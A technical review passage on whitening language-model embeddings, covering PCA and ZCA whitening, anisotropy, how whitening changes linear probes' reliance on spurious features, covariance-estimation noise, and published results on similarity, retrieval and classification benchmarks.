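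Whitened embeddings remain white after any rotation, so there are infinitely many whitening matrices. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that a matrix W whitens the data whenever WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, and compare five common choices. The formula above is PCA whitening, named after principal component analysis, the method of describing data by its directions of greatest variance. ZCA whitening (for zero-phase component analysis) adds a rotation back to the original coordinate system:

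W = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ = Σ^(−1/2)

Kessy and colleagues prove that, of all whitening transformations, ZCA changes the data least, as measured by the average squared distance between an embedding and its whitened version. In the example, ZCA maps the query to (2, 0) and B to (0, 2), and leaves A at (1, −1).

PCA and ZCA whitening differ only by a rotation, which preserves vector lengths and angles, so they give identical cosines. The choice between them matters when a later step treats coordinates separately, for example by discarding some to save storage. PCA orders the coordinates by their variance before whitening, so keeping only the first coordinate in the example would preserve length and lose the cooking time.

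### High cosines between unrelated texts

The example assumed a mean of zero, but real encoders often produce embeddings that lie in a narrow cone, far to one side of the origin. Researchers call this concentration in a few directions anisotropy, and often measure it by the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of random pairs of texts.

*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) reports this average for sentences in many languages. In a middle layer of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, the average was 0.92, and a single coordinate contributed 0.77 of that. The average was only 0.35 in a related model with additional training to compare sentences.

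If all embeddings have roughly the same norm, the average cosine is about

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + sum of the eigenvalues)

An average of 0.92 then means that the squared norm of the mean is 11.5 times the total variance. XLM-R's dominant coordinate is consistent with this, since it averaged −15.18 and so pushed every sentence in the same direction. Subtracting the mean removes this shared offset without requiring the covariance.

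Subtracting the mean does not equalize the variances, however. In the two-coordinate example, the average cosine is already about zero if the embeddings are spread symmetrically around their mean, yet length still determines most comparisons. A low average cosine is therefore weak evidence that no single property dominates an encoder's similarity scores.

The offset also differs between kinds of text. In the final layer of the sentence-comparison model, Hämmerl and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.17 for English Wikipedia sentences and 0.59 for Swahili ones. So a mean and covariance matrix calculated from one collection may fit another badly.

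### Why a probe favours directions of high variance

Whitening's effect on a linear probe is less obvious, because the probe learns its own weights. Whitening is reversible as long as every eigenvalue is positive, so any classifier that a probe can express on whitened embeddings has an equivalent on the original ones. But whitening changes which of these classifiers the probe learns in training.

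Holstege and colleagues study a probe that minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty proportional to ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights. Each label y is +1 or −1, and the probe's score for a text is wᵀx. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, then as the penalty shrinks towards zero the probe approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the w with the smallest ‖w‖² for which every example satisfies

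y wᵀx ≥ 1

The quantity on the left is the example's margin. It is positive when the score has the correct sign, and grows as the score moves further from zero.

One can describe the same classifier by its weights on the whitened coordinates, v = Λ^(1/2)Uᵀw. Every score stays the same, because vᵀz = wᵀx for centred data, but the penalty becomes

‖w‖² = Σ vₖ² / λₖ

where the sum runs over the eigenvectors. A weight along a direction with a large eigenvalue therefore costs little. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the probe should add 1 to the score of a text that is one standard deviation above average. If it uses length, the original weight is 1/3 and the penalty is 1/9. If it uses the cooking time, the weight is 1 and the penalty is 1. Length is nine times cheaper for the same effect, however well each direction predicts the label.

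A probe fitted to whitened embeddings minimises Σ vₖ² instead, so it no longer favours high-variance directions. The same argument applies if the penalty stays at a fixed positive strength. But without a penalty, if no set of weights classifies all the training examples correctly, logistic regression finds the same classifier before and after whitening. So whitening matters most for probes with a strong penalty, or with many coordinates and few training examples.

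For centred data, the new objective, Σ vₖ², is essentially the average squared margin over the training set. The whitened probe must still give every example a margin of at least 1, but the objective now penalises margins above 1. A probe that relies on a feature with large values tends to give very large margins to the many examples where the feature agrees with the label, so the objective discourages such a probe.

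### The synthetic experiment and its theorem

Holstege and colleagues tested the idea on their artificial dataset, in which the spurious attribute a equals the label y in 90% of training examples. It has three kinds of coordinates:

- The causal feature is y plus random noise with variance σ².
- The spurious feature is γ times the sum of a and random noise, which also has variance σ². The factor γ makes the spurious feature larger without making it more informative.
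- The remaining q coordinates are pure noise, unrelated to y or a.

The experiment used 1,000 training examples, with σ = 0.1 and γ = 5. In the test data, a agreed with y only half the time.

On the original data, the probe used the spurious feature to classify most examples. For the roughly 100 exceptions, it fit accidental patterns in the noise coordinates, and these patterns do not recur in new data. Adding noise coordinates created more such patterns and lowered the probe's test accuracy. With whitening, both average and worst-group accuracy were nearly perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and remained much higher than the ordinary probe's when there were more.

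Their Theorem 1 gives the weights that the whitened max-margin classifier approaches. It assumes that the labels are exactly balanced, that all the noise follows a normal distribution, and that the correlation ρ between y and a lies strictly between 0 and 1. It also assumes that q and the number of examples n both grow without limit, while q/n approaches a constant ψ greater than 1. With ζ = 1 + σ², the weights on the two informative features approach

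causal: (ζ − ρ²) / (ζ² − ρ²)

spurious: ρσ² / (γ(ζ² − ρ²))

An attribute that agrees with the label 90% of the time has ρ = 0.8. With σ = 0.1 and γ = 5, the causal weight is 0.973 and the spurious weight is 0.0042. The spurious feature's values are five times as large as the causal feature's, so its effect on the score is its weight times γ, or 0.021, which is about a fiftieth of the causal feature's effect.

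The factor γ cancels in that multiplication, so enlarging the spurious feature no longer changes the whitened probe's predictions. This is an improvement over the original embeddings, where a feature's size affects how much the probe uses it.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that when the data has more examples than coordinates, the whitened classifier puts all its weight on the causal feature. However, this result requires σ = 0, which makes the causal feature equal to the label. A method can give more weight to a perfect predictor than to one that is right 90% of the time without having any special resistance to spurious features.

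### When the spurious feature is the cleaner signal

The proof of Theorem 1 makes it possible to see what the whitened probe is looking for. When there are more noise coordinates than examples, the probe can give every training example a margin of exactly 1, which means that each score equals its label. The solution then has a simple form, and its weights on the two informative features approach

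Σ⁻¹ E[xy]

Here x contains only those two features, Σ is their covariance matrix, and E[xy] is the average of each feature multiplied by the label. This is the formula for least-squares regression, which predicts one quantity from several others with the smallest squared error. Regression gives a feature more weight the more it improves the prediction once the other features are taken into account. The formula does not depend on whether changing a feature would change the correct label.

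In the experiment, the causal feature was also by far the better predictor. Its noise was small, so its sign almost always matched the label, while the spurious attribute was wrong 10% of the time. To separate the two explanations, one can make the causal feature noisier. Raise its noise variance from 0.01 to 1, keep the spurious feature's at 0.01, and set γ = 1. The proof still works with unequal noise, and the formula gives

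Σ = [2, 0.8; 0.8, 1.01] and E[xy] = (1, 0.8)

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. The weights are then 0.37/1.38 = 0.27 for the causal feature and 0.80/1.38 = 0.58 for the spurious one. Whitening now produces a classifier that relies mainly on the shortcut.

The original probe can even do better than the whitened one here. With a very strong penalty, a logistic probe's weights are proportional to E[xy] on the original features and to Σ⁻¹E[xy] after whitening. The table compares probes with these weights on examples where the spurious attribute disagrees with the label, leaving out the noise coordinates.

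| Causal feature's noise variance | Size of spurious feature (γ) | Accuracy without whitening | Accuracy with whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 58% | 13% |

The first row is close to the published experiment, and there whitening solves the problem completely. In the second row, whitening removes the advantage the spurious feature got from its size, but the probe still follows that feature because it is the better predictor. In the last row, the causal feature has the larger variance (2 compared with 1.01), so the probe's bias toward high-variance directions had favoured it. Whitening removes that advantage and lowers accuracy from 58% to 13%.

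The noisier settings are probably more realistic for search, because an encoder can represent a document's length quite precisely, but it is hard to tell from a single vector whether the document answers a query. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that probes can rely on spurious features for reasons other than high variance. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature in MultiNLI, where whitening made no significant difference to worst-group accuracy.

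When two features are correlated, as causal and spurious features are in biased training data, the eigenvectors are usually mixtures of both. In the last row of the table, the main eigenvector is (0.87, 0.49), so it contains a large share of each feature. Removing correlation between the coordinates of an embedding doesn't give each feature its own coordinate or remove either feature's correlation with the label. It also leaves nonlinear dependence between coordinates, which a covariance matrix doesn't measure.

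### Small eigenvalues amplify noise

Whitening divides each direction by √λ, the standard deviation of the embeddings along it, so it most enlarges the directions in which embeddings vary least. It multiplies a direction with variance 0.0001 by 100. If that direction contains only rounding errors or accidental differences between texts, whitening gives them the same influence as a direction that tracks the topic.

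Estimation makes this worse, because the covariance matrix comes from a sample of texts. Suppose the true variance is 1 in each of 768 directions, so that the embeddings need no whitening at all. With 1,000 normally distributed embeddings, a standard result on random matrices puts the estimated eigenvalues roughly between

(1 − √0.768)² = 0.015 and (1 + √0.768)² = 3.5

Along the direction with the lowest estimated variance, whitening multiplies embeddings by about 8 when the right factor is 1. The texts in the sample then have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, as intended, but new texts have a standard deviation of about 8. The direction can therefore dominate new texts' similarity scores, even though its low estimated variance was an accident of the sample. With 100,000 texts, the variance estimates would lie between about 0.83 and 1.18, and the error would be minor.

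The synthetic experiment contains the same problem in a sharper form. Theorem 1 also gives the size of the weights on the noise coordinates. From this one can work out how much random variation those coordinates add to the score of a new example. Its variance is

τ² / (ψ − 1), where τ² = σ²(ζ − ρ²) / (ζ² − ρ²)

With the published settings, τ² is 0.0097. When there are twice as many noise coordinates as examples (ψ = 2), the added standard deviation is 0.10, which is too small to matter compared with a causal weight of 0.973. When there are only 1% more noise coordinates than examples (ψ = 1.01), the added standard deviation is 0.99, and accuracy on examples where the spurious attribute disagrees with the label falls from nearly 100% to about 83%. Accuracy falls further as ψ approaches 1.

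Holstege and colleagues observed this failure in their simulations when q equaled n. They explain that with far fewer noise coordinates, the probe is very unlikely to be able to fit the training labels with noise, while with far more, it can spread the fit over many small weights. Adding noise coordinates can therefore make the problem worse when q is below n and better when q is above it.

The usual remedy is to change the estimated eigenvalues before dividing by their square roots. *Isotropy Matters* (2024), a paper on searching for computer code, adds a constant ε to each of them and calls the result Soft-ZCA:

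W = U (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ

If the eigenvalues are 9, 1 and 0.01, full whitening multiplies the three directions by 0.33, 1 and 10. Adding ε = 0.1 to each eigenvalue changes the factors to 0.33, 0.95 and 3.0, so the lowest-variance direction is amplified much less and the other two hardly change. With ε = 10, the factors are 0.23, 0.30 and 0.32, which are nearly equal, so the result is close to no whitening. A large ε therefore protects against noise but restores most of the high-variance direction's advantage.

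Holstege and colleagues instead use nonlinear shrinkage, a method by Ledoit and Wolf that keeps the estimated eigenvectors and adjusts each eigenvalue separately. In the limit where the numbers of texts and coordinates grow in proportion, these adjustments minimize the sum of squared differences between the entries of the adjusted matrix and those of the true covariance matrix. Theorem 1 covers whitening with the unadjusted covariance matrix, so it doesn't directly describe the version they recommend.

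The two versions did not differ significantly on their three benchmarks. MultiNLI has 206,175 training examples in their setup, far more than BERT's 768 coordinates, so there was little estimation error to correct. Shrinkage matters more when only a few thousand texts from a specialised collection are available. It can correct a poor estimate of the variance in a direction, but it doesn't show whether that direction holds meaning, style or noise.

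### The "causal" inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) arrive at whitening by asking how to measure angles between the vectors inside a language model. They propose an inner product (a generalised dot product) that they call causal. The name suggests that whitening might separate causal features from spurious ones after all.

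A language model represents the text so far by a context vector h and each possible next token by an output vector t. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(hᵀt). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the inverse of A's transpose, doesn't change any probability. For example, making the first coordinate of every output vector ten times larger and that of every context vector ten times smaller would change the angles between the output vectors but not the model's predictions. We therefore can't determine from the predictions which angles are the right ones.

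Park and colleagues settle the question by appealing to concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The direction for a concept is the average difference between the output vectors of such word pairs. An inner product counts as causal if the directions of separable concepts are always orthogonal under it, meaning that their inner product is zero. The one that they use in practice is

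⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(t)⁻¹ b

where Cov(t) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted once. This is the ordinary dot product after ZCA whitening of the vocabulary.

If each token t gets a score of aᵀCov(t)⁻¹t on concept a, and a score on concept b computed the same way, the covariance of the two scores over the vocabulary is exactly ⟨a, b⟩. Two concepts are therefore orthogonal if their scores are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If French tokens had higher gender scores than English ones, the gender and language directions would not be orthogonal, even though a writer can choose gender and language independently.

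The method also has practical limits. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that it needs concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, which rules out truthfulness, for instance. A pair can also be ambiguous. The difference between "king" and "queen" could represent gender, a change of initial letter or adjacent ranks in a pack of cards.

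The theory doesn't carry over directly to search, either. It covers only a language model's last layer and relies on being able to change the output vectors and context vectors in opposite ways. Whitening a dense retriever's embeddings applies the same matrix to queries and documents, so the two changes don't cancel and can alter the ranking.

Experiments on the language model LLaMA 2 seemed to support the theory, because separable concepts had nearly orthogonal directions. But Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that directions in almost any high-dimensional space would be nearly orthogonal, whether or not they represent anything. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The smallest LLaMA 2 model has 4,096 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of 0.016,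 so 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also repeats the analysis with output vectors from an untrained model, which can't have learned any concepts, and reports the same geometry. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, accept that this weakens the original evidence. The objection shows that near-orthogonality is a poor test of the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

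Departures from orthogonality are more informative, since chance rarely produces large ones. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for them in three newer language models, using 28 contrasts between pairs of languages, such as English and French. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to follow known relationships between languages. Contrasts that share a language can overlap even when the languages are unrelated. English–French and English–German both subtract English, so their cosine would be 0.5 if the three languages had equally strong and unrelated directions. Marinov and colleagues also found larger overlaps for languages that the models represent poorly, so some of the exceptions may come from badly estimated directions rather than similarity between languages.

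## When does whitening help on new data, and when does it hurt?

Whether whitening helps depends on which properties account for most of the variation among embeddings, and only experiments can show this for real encoders. Most experiments whiten the embeddings of a trained encoder and repeat a standard benchmark. Whitening has raised sentence-similarity scores for language models not trained to compare sentences, and it has improved two BERT-based retrievers on collections outside their training data. It has mostly lowered accuracy in text classification.

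### Sentence similarity

In a sentence-similarity benchmark, people rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and researchers calculate the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosines between the two sentences' embeddings. There is no classifier to train, so the result depends entirely on the geometry of the embeddings. The scores below are correlations multiplied by 100.

In *WhiteningBERT*, Huang and colleagues whitened four language models and tested them on seven of these benchmarks. One of the seven, SICK, went against the trend:

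| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | SICK |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.97 → 67.76 | 63.75 → 60.28 |
| RoBERTa-base | 59.53 → 67.72 | 60.75 → 59.56 |
| DistilBERT | 64.12 → 68.30 | 63.84 → 58.31 |
| LaBSE | 71.56 → 71.71 | 68.36 → 63.27 |

LaBSE gained almost nothing on average. It is the only one of the four models whose training included matching whole sentences with their translations. Huang and colleagues suggest its embeddings were already good enough to leave little room for improvement.

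Later results mostly fit this explanation. Hämmerl and colleagues found that ZCA whitening and similar transformations improved multilingual language models on cross-lingual similarity tasks, but did little or nothing for a model that had also been trained to compare sentences. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) report in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* that whitening improved the scores of BERT and LLaMA on similarity tasks, but not those of SimCSE, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small or two models trained with a method called AnglE. They conjecture that whitening works only before fine-tuning. Contrastive training already pushes unrelated texts apart, so it may have much of the same effect as whitening.

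### Which texts supply the mean and covariance?

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, compared two sources of texts for estimating the mean and the covariance matrix. One was the benchmark's own sentences, including the test sentences but not their ratings. The other was a collection of natural language inference (NLI) data. They also tried keeping only the directions of highest variance, 256 of them for the base models and 384 for the large ones. Averaged over the same seven benchmarks, their scores are:

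| Model | No whitening | NLI sentences, all directions | Benchmark's sentences, all directions | NLI sentences, fewer directions | Benchmark's sentences, fewer directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.7 | 67.6 | 69.2 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| BERT-large | 62.6 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| SBERT-base | 75.0 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 77.7 |
| SBERT-large | 76.6 | 77.7 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 78.5 |

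SBERT is BERT fine-tuned on NLI data to compare sentences. Whitening still improved its scores by one or two points in most of these tests, so it can help even after fine-tuning.

Fitting whitening to the benchmark's own sentences helped the two plain BERT models. For SBERT, it was no better than using NLI sentences unless Su and colleagues also dropped the low-variance directions. On SICK, using the benchmark's own sentences lowered the scores of all four models by 1.0 to 4.9 points, while using NLI sentences changed them by −0.6 to +2.1 points. Dropping the low-variance directions recovered 1.5 to 2.5 points of the loss. This suggests that whitening had amplified noise in those directions, though it doesn't explain why SICK was affected more than the other benchmarks.

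These results are some reason to fit whitening to a search engine's own documents, which are available in advance, but they don't come from tests of search. The whitening would also be fitted without any queries. If queries and documents have different average embeddings, subtracting the documents' mean leaves the queries off-centre.

A third source is general text. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, estimated the mean and covariance from up to 100,000 samples for each model, drawn for most models from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then applied ZCA whitening, with a small constant added to each eigenvalue. WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 compare cosines with human ratings of word pairs, and STS-B does so for sentence pairs. The table gives changes in the correlation on its usual scale, where 1 is perfect agreement:

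| Model | Average cosine before whitening | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | +0.358 | +0.314 | +0.168 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | +0.113 | +0.191 | −0.002 |
| BERT | 0.821 | +0.098 | +0.054 | −0.055 |
| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 0.475 | −0.004 | −0.029 | −0.034 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.386 | +0.016 | +0.009 | −0.055 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | +0.109 | +0.083 | +0.039 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | −0.025 | +0.027 | −0.023 |

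Whitening helped most where the embeddings had been most concentrated. On WordSim-353, it raised the correlation between GPT-2's cosine similarities and human ratings from 0.263 to 0.620. But BERT and RoBERTa improved only on word pairs, not on sentences, and both SimCSE models got worse on sentences.

BERT's score on STS-B fell from 0.633 to 0.578 after whitening in Ono and colleagues' test, whereas Su and colleagues found that it rose from 59.04 to 68.19 or 71.34. Ono and colleagues suggest that WikiText-103 may differ too much from the SimCSE models' training data, and a similar mismatch could have affected BERT. But Ono and colleagues also used BERT's last layer, while Su and colleagues averaged the first and last layers, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the text sample.

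### Retrieval on new collections

Jung, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, trained two retrievers on each of three collections: MS MARCO, Robust04 (news articles) and ClueWeb09b (web pages). They tested every version on all three collections using re-ranking, in which the retriever orders a list of candidate documents instead of searching the whole collection.

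One retriever, RepBERT, adds up a text's token vectors to get a single embedding. The other, ColBERT, combines the cosines of separate token vectors, so the transformation has to be applied to each token. Jung and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance from the training collection and used them on the test collection without fitting any part of the method to the new documents.

They also tested normalizing flows. A flow is a reversible neural network trained to transform embeddings so that they follow a standard bell-curve distribution. Like whitening, a flow doesn't need relevance labels, but it can also remove nonlinear dependence between coordinates. Of the two flows they tried, Glow performed better.

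The table gives nDCG@10 for RepBERT, with whitening or Glow applied to whole-text embeddings, and MRR@10 for ColBERT. MRR@10 is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document in the top ten, or 0 if there is none.

| Trained on | Tested on | RepBERT | RepBERT, whitened | RepBERT, Glow | ColBERT | ColBERT, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | MS MARCO | 0.330 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.866 | 0.901 |
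| MS MARCO | Robust04 | 0.216 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.561 | 0.644 |
| MS MARCO | ClueWeb09b | 0.159 | 0.207 | 0.209 | 0.535 | 0.546 |
| Robust04 | Robust04 | 0.344 | 0.347 | 0.354 | 0.622 | 0.654 |
| Robust04 | MS MARCO | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.343 | 0.666 | 0.708 |
| Robust04 | ClueWeb09b | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.408 | 0.445 |
| ClueWeb09b | ClueWeb09b | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.228 | 0.514 | 0.521 |
| ClueWeb09b | MS MARCO | 0.347 | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.795 | 0.804 |
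| ClueWeb09b | Robust04 | 0.289 | 0.309 | 0.325 | 0.571 | 0.623 |

Whitening raised the score in all 18 comparisons, including the 12 in which the test collection was new. With only three training runs per setting, some of the smaller gains were not statistically significant. Six of the 12 gains on new collections were significant.

The most striking transfer was from MS MARCO to Robust04 with ColBERT, where nDCG@10 rose from 0.343 to 0.429 with Glow and to 0.412 with whitening. Both scores are higher than the 0.402 that ColBERT reached after training on Robust04 itself. This comparison favors the transferred models because the model trained on Robust04 had no transformation and far less training data (7,500 examples, compared with 372,000 from MS MARCO). With whitening, the model trained on Robust04 scored 0.423, which is better than the whitened transfer and only slightly worse than the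 transfer with Glow.

The gains from whitening the RepBERT model trained on MS MARCO need similar caution. Without whitening, that model scored 0.330 on MS MARCO, lower than the 0.347 of the version trained on the much smaller ClueWeb09b. A retriever should do best on the collection it was trained on, so something probably went wrong in this training, possibly because Jung and colleagues replaced RepBERT's dot product with a cosine. Whitening may have repaired part of this problem, and a better-trained model might have gained less. The ColBERT results are more convincing because they had no such anomaly.

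With RepBERT, one can whiten either the token vectors or their sum. When the training and test collections were the same, whitening the token vectors worked better on Robust04 (0.373 vs. 0.347) and ClueWeb09b (0.237 vs. 0.219), but worse on MS MARCO (0.388 vs. 0.406). Jung and colleagues suggest that which works better depends on query length, since queries are often a few keywords in the first two collections and full sentences in MS MARCO.

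Both retrievers date from 2020, and some indirect evidence suggests that the gains would be smaller for newer encoders. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) studied six contrastively trained encoders and looked for outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with extreme average values. Whitening had made such coordinates less extreme in RepBERT. In five of the six encoders, removing the outlier dimensions changed retrieval scores no more than removing the same number of other coordinates. The exception, E5-Mistral, scored higher without its 32 outlier dimensions (0.651) than without 32 others (0.626). But removing a few coordinates is a much smaller change than whitening, so these results can't rule out a benefit from equalising all the variances.

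### Do better scores mean less reliance on shortcuts?

Whitening can raise a model's score on a similarity benchmark without removing a spurious feature. It enlarges low-variance directions, and if some of these carry meaning, cosine similarities will match human judgements better, even if the embeddings contain as much information about length or style as before.

The transfer results offer a rough test of whether whitening works mainly by removing shortcuts peculiar to the training collection. If it does, it should help more on other collections than on the training collection, where those shortcuts still work. For ColBERT, the average gain in MRR@10 was 0.025 on the training collection and 0.039 on the others, which is in the predicted direction. For RepBERT, the average gain in nDCG@10 was nearly the same on the training collection (0.035) and the others (0.037), which suggests a general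 improvement in ranking. This comparison would miss a shortcut that works in all three collections.

To test this directly, one could take pairs of documents that differ in only one surface property, such as where the answer appears, whiten their embeddings, and check whether the difference in their scores shrinks relative to the differences between relevant and irrelevant documents. The similarity and retrieval experiments described here did not vary a surface property this way.

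Ono and colleagues come closer, because they measured particular associations. They ran ten Word Embedding Association Tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Each test checks whether one set of words, such as names of flowers, has higher cosines with pleasant words than another set, such as names of insects. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance after whitening and 10 gained it. For GPT-2, the effect size in the test of musical instruments and weapons went from −0.87, which would mean that weapons are more pleasant, to 1.05.

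Ono and colleagues interpret such changes as corrections, which is plausible for flowers and weapons because people's associations with them are well established. It is less clear for the three tests that compare European-American and African-American names, which account for eight of the 12 lost associations. BERT lost its association in all three, while RoBERTa lost none. Whitening shrinks any association that lies along a high-variance direction, whether it is an artefact or a real bias in the model. Without an independent measure of the model's bias, we can't tell whether the measurement before or after whitening is right.

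### Why do the classification results disagree?

Classification is a better setting for testing shortcuts because some benchmarks label the spurious feature. The two main papers on whitening before classification disagree. Forooghi and colleagues advise against it, while Holstege and colleagues recommend considering it whenever spurious correlations are a concern.

Forooghi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings from eight models, on seven datasets that included film reviews, product reviews and types of question. Averaged over five whitening methods, accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. BERT's average fell from 79.5% to 76.3%, text-embedding-3-small's from 84.5% to 77.3%, and LLaMA's from 81.5% to 66.2%.

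Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three benchmarks, each with a known spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell images of waterbirds from images of landbirds. Waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on this benchmark by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, a set of photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. On MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is a negation word, whitening made no significant difference with BERT or the newer DeBERTa-v3.

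The disagreement is partly between images and text, but no significant difference on MultiNLI is much better than a loss of 15 points. Three things might explain this gap.

Forooghi and colleagues measured average accuracy on test data that resembles the training data. Spurious features remain useful on such data, so a classifier that stops using them will look worse. Suppose 95% of examples follow the spurious pattern. A classifier that is right on 99% of these and 60% of the exceptions has an average accuracy of 97.1%. One that is right on 96% and 75% averages 95.0%, although its worst-group accuracy (here, its accuracy on the exceptions) is 15 points higher.

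This could explain a loss of two or three points like BERT's, but hardly LLaMA's. Whitening doesn't always cause such a loss, either. Holstege and colleagues found that it also raised the unweighted average of the groups' accuracies on both image benchmarks, so the worst group's gains outweighed any losses in other groups.

**Estimating the covariance.** The losses in Forooghi and colleagues' results grow as the number of texts per coordinate falls. The table shows this for two datasets of favourable and unfavourable reviews, MR (10,664 texts) and CR (3,777 texts):

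| Model | Coordinates | MR: texts per coordinate | MR: change in accuracy | CR: texts per coordinate | CR: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 13.9 | −2.2 | 4.9 | −4.0 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 6.9 | −5.0 | 2.5 | −9.9 |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 2.6 | −11.2 | 0.9 | −29.6 |

Forooghi and colleagues note that the losses grow with the number of coordinates but don't test why. For LLaMA on CR, where accuracy fell from 90.4% to 60.8%, a step in Holstege and colleagues' proof of Theorem 1 offers an explanation. When there are at least as many coordinates as texts, whitening a set of n texts will normally give every pair of them the same cosine:

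cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) = −1 / (n − 1)

For example, whitening moves three texts in two dimensions to the corners of an equilateral triangle, wherever they were before (unless they lay on one line). With 3,777 texts, the cosine between every pair is −0.0003. A favourable review is then no closer to other favourable reviews than to unfavourable ones, so a classifier trained on some of the reviews learns nothing that helps it classify the rest. This is exactly true only if the whitening was fitted to the training and test texts together. If it was fitted to the training texts alone, they still become equidistant, and the whitening amplifies the noise in the test texts.

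On Waterbirds, whitening helped despite few examples per coordinate, and shrinkage made no significant difference. The image encoder, ResNet-50, produces 2,048 coordinates, so there are only 2.3 images for each. The small sample may have done little harm partly because Holstege and colleagues had fine-tuned each encoder on the classification task before fitting the probe. This would make the classes much easier to separate than in the general-purpose embeddings that Forooghi and colleagues used.

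Whitening changes which directions a regularization penalty on the weights favours, so the best penalty strength may change too. Holstege and colleagues chose the strength separately for each version of the embeddings, from 24 values, using a validation set with the same spurious correlation. A poorly chosen penalty could exaggerate the harm from whitening. But Forooghi and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion with several other classifiers, including random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no penalty of this kind, so regularization is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

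The covariance estimate seems to best explain the very large losses, while any of the three explanations could account for BERT's smaller ones. Rerunning Forooghi and colleagues' classifiers with shrinkage, on datasets where both average and worst-group accuracy can be measured, would help separate the three explanations.

The MultiNLI result is informative about shortcuts even though the scores barely changed. Holstege and colleagues measured how much a probe with weights w relies on high-variance directions by the Rayleigh quotient,

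wᵀΣw / wᵀw

which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of the directions that the probe uses. Whitening lowered this number on MultiNLI, as it did on the image benchmarks, so the probe had indeed moved to directions of lower variance. Worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. In this case, then, relying less on high-variance directions did not mean relying less on the spurious feature. This fits Holstege and colleagues' suggestion that negation may not be a high-variance feature in MultiNLI.

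Whitening also helps less when another method has already dealt with the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, it still improved Deep Feature Reweighting, which fits the probe to data with equal numbers from each group. On CelebA and MultiNLI, it did not significantly improve any of the three existing methods that Holstege and colleagues tried, and it lowered the worst-group accuracy of one of them, NeuronTune, by 0.8 points on MultiNLI.

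### Is isotropy a good goal?

Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropy, which much of the work on whitening assumes is desirable in itself, conflicts with classification. They measure isotropy with IsoScore, which compares the variances along the eigenvectors and is 1 when they are all equal. IsoScore ignores the mean, so unlike the average cosine, it doesn't depend on how far the embeddings are from the origin.

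They argue that clear clusters require texts with the same label to be close together and texts with different labels to be far apart, while isotropy requires texts to spread out in every direction, whatever their labels. A linear classifier best meets its training objective when all texts with the same label share a single point. With two labels, all the variance then lies along the line between the two points.

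If embeddings with 768 coordinates are perfectly white, a method that groups texts by distance could hardly find two classes of equal size. The classes are furthest apart when one direction separates them completely, with one class at +1 and the other at −1. The remaining 767 directions each have a variance of 1 within both classes. The average squared distance between two texts is then 2 × 767 = 1,534 if they belong to the same class, and 1,534 + 4 = 1,538 if they don't.

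A linear classifier could still separate the classes perfectly using only the first direction, so isotropy rules out tight clusters but not accurate linear classification. It can make the useful direction harder to find from few examples, because that direction no longer stands out by its variance. This is a reason to expect some loss of accuracy on small datasets.

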